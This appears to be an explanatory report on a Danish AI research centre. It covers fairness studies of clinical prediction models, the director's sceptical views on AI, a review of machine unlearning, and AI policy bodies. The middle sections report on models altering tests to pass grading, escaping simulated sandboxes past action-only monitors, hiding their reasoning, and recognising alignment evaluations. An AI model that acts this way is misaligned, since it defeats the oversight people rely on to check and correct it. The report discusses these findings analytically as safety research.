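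Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, note that many definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible, so the right choice depends on the clinical use. Similar conflicts can appear in practice. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a study of pneumonia detection, a correction reduced the gap in specificity between men and women from 7.3 to 2.5 percentage points. But the gap in sensitivity grew from 2.0 to 5.6 points, although the study was too small to rule out chance.

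In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), Petersen, Ganz and colleagues prefer to judge a model by its risk scores before anyone turns them into a yes or no. The team included Aasa Feragen, also a collaboratory lead, and the paper lists the centre as an affiliation. They require the scores to be about equally well calibrated in every group. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out to have the disease. They also require the model to be about equally good in every group at separating people with the disease from people without it. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave everyone their group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but of little use. Unlike the two goals in the invented example, these requirements can both hold when disease rates differ between groups.

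The researchers tried this on a model that predicted depression from demographic data in a national health register. They used two sets of about 240,000 people, one for training and the other for validation and testing. Calibration was very good overall. However, the chance that the model gave a random person with depression a higher risk score than a random person without it ranged from about 60% to 75% across groups, compared with 50% for guessing.

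That difference matters if a clinic treats the people with the highest scores first. In groups where depression is harder to predict, the model gives fewer extreme scores, so fewer people are treated early. Well-calibrated scores can therefore still lead a clinic to share out treatment unfairly.

Fairness is also hard to test in small groups. The same researchers tested a model that predicted reoffending among 4,652 young people in Catalonia. They left out any group with fewer than 100 people in the test data, but the results for the remaining small groups were still too uncertain to show whether the model was fair. So failing to find a difference in a small group is weak evidence that none exists.

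Adding data from a disadvantaged group, though an obvious remedy, can have surprising effects. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues studied this with brain scans for Alzheimer's disease in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022), which the centre partly funded. They built training sets of 379 people in which women made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and kept the share of people with the disease constant. They trained two types of model: a simple formula that used age and three brain volumes, and a neural network that analysed the whole scan. They tested each model on equal numbers of men and women.

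The mix of men and women in the training data did not significantly affect how well the simple formula performed, and the formula was also more accurate overall. The neural network tended to do better for both sexes when the training data had more women and fewer men. The trend was statistically significant in only three of eight comparisons, all of them in people with mild cognitive impairment, which can precede Alzheimer's. The researchers suggest that women's scans may be more informative because of differences in how the disease develops, but they did not test this.

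A medical model can be equally accurate across patient groups on a test set and still be unfair, because the diagnoses in the test data may themselves be biased. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) explain how in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. If doctors overlook a disease more often in women, the records will list some ill women as healthy. A model trained on those records learns to overlook such women too. It still scores well on test data with the same mistakes, so more testing on the same records cannot reveal the problem.

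The researchers advise collecting better data as well as more of it. They warn against making a model equally accurate for everyone by making it worse for the groups it serves best. As an example of a better approach, they cite a skin disease project in which other researchers retrained models on diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, which greatly reduced the differences in accuracy between skin colours.

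## How the centre's work relates to the risks of advanced AI

Most tests that P1's researchers have built examine a single answer or risk score. Some of the most serious worries about AI involve systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and whether people can still check and stop them. None of the centre's seven collaboratories is devoted to that problem. The centre's director, Serge Belongie, is wary of how people talk about AI.

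### Belongie's view

In a podcast in October 2025, Belongie described AI as part of the long history of automation. He argued that people should treat it as statistics and software until someone proves otherwise, and that it is a mistake to take chatbots for people. These are his own views, not the centre's.

The view is stronger than a flat denial that AI could be anything new, because it is open to evidence. It only puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is more than a program. If a chatbot writes that it is afraid of being switched off, for example, the sentence can be explained without any fear, because its developers trained it on vast amounts of human writing, including fiction about frightened machines. The comparison with automation is also useful in practice. The Scandinavian unions of the 1970s won their say over computers at work without needing a theory of machine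 minds, and bargaining, product testing and liability law can apply to AI as well.

Other researchers worry about chatbots that seem human. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) write that people naturally tend to treat conversational technology as human and that the design of chatbots reinforces this tendency. In *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, written for the American privacy organisation EPIC, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue that describing chatbots in human terms is inaccurate and helps large technology companies steer the debate on regulation. Treating chatbots as human can also hurt users directly. On Bluesky, Belongie drew attention to a talk by Giada Pistilli, who found that chatbots fail to set boundaries when users are most vulnerable, for instance when they express love or loneliness.

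Belongie has long disliked grand language about AI. In *The Difference Is*, an interview on the investor LDV Capital's blog before a March 2024 event, he objected to the term "foundation model" and preferred the plainer "large self-supervised models". He joked that a university department in the 1980s might as well have sold its chips as "Singularity Chips". He also thought claims that AI would completely replace certain physicians were overblown.

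In the same interview, however, he said that AI researchers "cannot turn a blind eye to the human impacts of their work", and he named misinformation as one of the most significant challenges society faces. One of the centre's long-range projects, or "moonshots", was meant to help stop it. His group was planning a catalogue of the stories people tell about the world, so that researchers could see which of them a post or meme draws on. The catalogue was meant to help researchers understand and predict the behaviour of people and bots, not to determine whether a claim is true.

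His Bluesky posts from early 2026 add little on advanced AI. He quoted a speaker, the computer scientist Amy Loutfi, as saying that "AI is everywhere, but it is not everything". The remark fits his outlook, but quoting it doesn't amount to taking a position.

### Why some researchers want a different kind of work

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, was far more pessimistic at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

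Developers train a model by rewarding it for high scores, but a score is only a stand-in for being useful to people. For example, a coding system that earns credit when its program passes a set of tests can write a better program or alter the tests. Christiano worries that models are learning to game the grading, and that more capable ones will do it in ways people cannot detect.

One distinguished expert's forecast is still weak evidence about dates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has stronger evidence on oversight. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Reading that reasoning is one of the main ways to detect misbehaviour,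 and the institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments for running programs safely). Recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, the result is evidence of ability, not of an inclination to escape.

Another of its findings, which is harder to dismiss, is that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. If a model can tell that it may be in a test, its good behaviour there is a less reliable guide to how it will behave elsewhere.

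These systems are also getting more freedom to act. *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), a summary by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), lists growing capabilities and more autonomous AI agents among the findings of an international panel led by Yoshua Bengio.

### Where the two views part

The disagreement is not about whether AI has a mind. Christiano's argument does not require AI to have one, and Belongie could accept every result from the UK institute and still call the models software.

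Ordinary software can behave differently in a test without being a person. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with code that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An investigator could find that code and have it removed because people had written it, but no programmer wrote a routine that makes a language model recognise an evaluation, so there is no equivalent code to remove.

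The two views differ mainly on whether the usual ways of keeping software safe (testing it before release, reading its logs and fixing what goes wrong) will be enough for systems that act on their own. The evidence since October 2025 favours Christiano's view on this point. It is much less conclusive about whether a takeover is likely within three years, and it gives no reason to treat a chatbot as a person. Belongie's podcast came out 14 months before the institute's report, so it was not a response to the report.

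If the usual methods are not enough, researchers need experiments in which a system can act, may recognise that it is being tested and has a way to get around its monitor. The centre's faithfulness tests are relevant because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on that reasoning being faithful. But the tests used models that answered short questions and had nothing to gain from misleading anyone. YODA's plans for alignment deal mainly with whose values a system should follow, which is a separate problem.

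### Can a model be made to forget?

One possible safeguard is machine unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model so that safety depends less on who uses the model or what goals it pursues. Amartya Sanyal of the University of Copenhagen co-wrote a critical review of this method with 18 others. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) concludes that unlearning can be one part of a safety strategy but is not enough on its own.

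Sanyal is not among the main contributors, and the contribution statement does not describe Sanyal's role. P1 does not appear in Sanyal's affiliation or in the acknowledgements, so the paper is best read as university work.

Unlearning starts with a "forget set" of examples that represent the unwanted knowledge. The aim is a model that no longer shows this knowledge but otherwise works as well as before. Training normally adjusts a model to minimise the loss, L = −E[log M(y | x)], where M(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the text y after the input x, and E is the average over the examples. The most direct unlearning method, gradient ascent, instead increases L on the forget set, so the model becomes less likely to produce those texts. It also tends to damage unrelated knowledge, because the same internal settings serve many purposes.

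Other methods avoid some of that damage but have weaknesses of their own.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task vectors | Train a copy on the forget set, measure how its settings changed and subtract that change from the original | Results depend heavily on the chosen settings |
| Representation misdirection | Push the model's internal signals for a dangerous topic towards random noise | Further training can undo it |
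| Fine-tuning on curated data | Teach the model to refuse, or replace sensitive names and terms | Someone has to create the new data |
| Adversarial training | Attack the model during unlearning so that the removal holds up better | Less efficient |

Barez and colleagues distinguish removing data from removing an ability. Unlearning is most promising for removing specific items such as a person's address, although current checks can give only a probability that the address is gone. The ability to break into a computer network comes from many pieces of ordinary knowledge about programming and networks, so a model that has lost the instructions for one attack may still be able to work them out from the rest. To prevent this, developers would have to remove knowledge that ordinary programmers need.

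The choice is harder because the same knowledge can be useful or dangerous depending on the context. For example, details of a security flaw can help an engineer repair it or a thief exploit it. A model without that knowledge might also miss the same flaw in code it writes, so removing the knowledge could make the model less safe.

Current unlearning methods may not actually remove knowledge from a model. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which a small amount of further training restored the knowledge, even when the new training data was harmless and unrelated. This is a serious problem for models that anyone can download and retrain. Another study they cite traced much of the effect of representation misdirection to noise that disrupts the model when a dangerous topic comes up, so the knowledge may still be there. Evaluators who only ask the model dangerous questions would miss this,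 so Barez and colleagues want them to actively try to recover the knowledge.

Repeated requests add to the damage, since each round starts with a model that earlier rounds have already weakened.

The paper is a review without new experiments. It shows that the methods available by January 2025 often failed, and it gives a good reason to expect that unlearning broad abilities will be difficult. It does not prove that no method can work, so its evidence does not quite support the claim that the limits are "fundamental". Some of its warnings, such as models finding new chemical routes after unlearning, are possibilities more than documented events.

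Barez and colleagues propose using unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of its own situation, so that evaluators can see how the model behaves without that knowledge. This bears directly on models that recognise tests. The paper's reasoning suggests it would be hard, because a capable model might infer from clues in the task that it is being tested. It would still be a useful experiment, and it is closer to the problem the UK institute describes than anything in the plans of TrAI or YODA.

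### A workshop against the AI safety movement

Another Copenhagen professor, Anders Søgaard, questions the movement behind much of this research. In 2026 he received DKK 66,000 for a workshop on the movement's assumptions and power structures. The Carlsberg Foundation's grant summary, *Critical AI Safety Workshop* (2026), refers to the "alleged risks of AI to humanity" and describes the movement as entangled with Silicon Valley money and dominated by white, male Westerners. It also raises the question of whose vision of the future the movement protects.

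The Carlsberg Foundation also helps fund P1, but the grant lists only the University of Copenhagen as Søgaard's institution. The workshop is a university activity and does not represent the centre's position on AI safety.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes a similar case at more length in a position paper. It objects that people who tell stories about superintelligence treat technological progress as inevitable, and that they receive outsized resources because their ideas suit Silicon Valley. These are fair points about who sets priorities and which harms get attention, but they have no bearing on whether a monitor misses an escape from a sandbox, which anyone can check whatever they think of the people who built the test.

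### Routes into policy

The centre's most direct route to Danish decision-makers is CAISA, the National Centre for AI in Society, led by the universities of Copenhagen and Aalborg. Witten and Hennings report in *AAU part of new AI-center* (2025) that CAISA opened on 9 May 2025. According to the OECD's *Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2025), its task is to give authorities and companies a single source of advice, do independent research, and evaluate and monitor generative AI in practice. The OECD lists the initiative as non-binding.

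CAISA and P1 share researchers. The University of Copenhagen's *New national centre to strengthen responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2025) names ten chief researchers for CAISA, including Belongie, Søgaard and two of P1's collaboratory leads, Sune Lehmann and Thomas Moeslund. Moeslund is also CAISA's deputy director. The state gave CAISA DKK 50 million for its first three years, or almost 17 million a year, compared with about 27 million a year for P1.

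In late 2025 Belongie shared CAISA's brief on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks) and pointed readers to Søgaard's "AGI matrix", which sorts opinion into "Doomers, Bloomers, Deemers, Bleemers".

This work tries to influence decisions such as whether Denmark should host an AI gigafactory. The EU plans five, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, roughly 65 times as many as Denmark's Gefion supercomputer has, and Denmark has shown interest in hosting one. Bro and Søgaard (2026) discussed the proposal in a later brief, *En dansk gigafabrik til kunstig intelligens?* ("A Danish gigafactory for artificial intelligence?"), published in June. They found too little political and democratic debate about what such facilities are for and what they would lead to, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI gigafactories require political decisions* (2026).

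The centre's cooperation with its Nordic counterparts is less developed. It reports that the national academic AI centres of Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Finland and Iceland have signed a memorandum of understanding. They want to work together more closely and give universities a larger part in shaping AI. Such memorandums usually state intentions without committing anyone to spend money, so joint projects would be better evidence of cooperation.

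Belongie took over from Bernhard Schölkopf as president of ELLIS in October 2025, when the network had 43 sites in 16 countries, according to ELLIS's *American AI expert sets his sights on Europe* (2025). ELLIS is setting up a permanent office near the European Parliament, in a building due to open in early 2027. In October 2026 ELLIS quoted Belongie as saying that the office would let the network "contribute scientific perspectives to discussions about the future of AI in Europe".

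Not all of those perspectives will match his. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, argues that Europe needs a preparedness plan for artificial general intelligence. An official who hears from ELLIS in Brussels would do well to ask which researchers the advice comes from.
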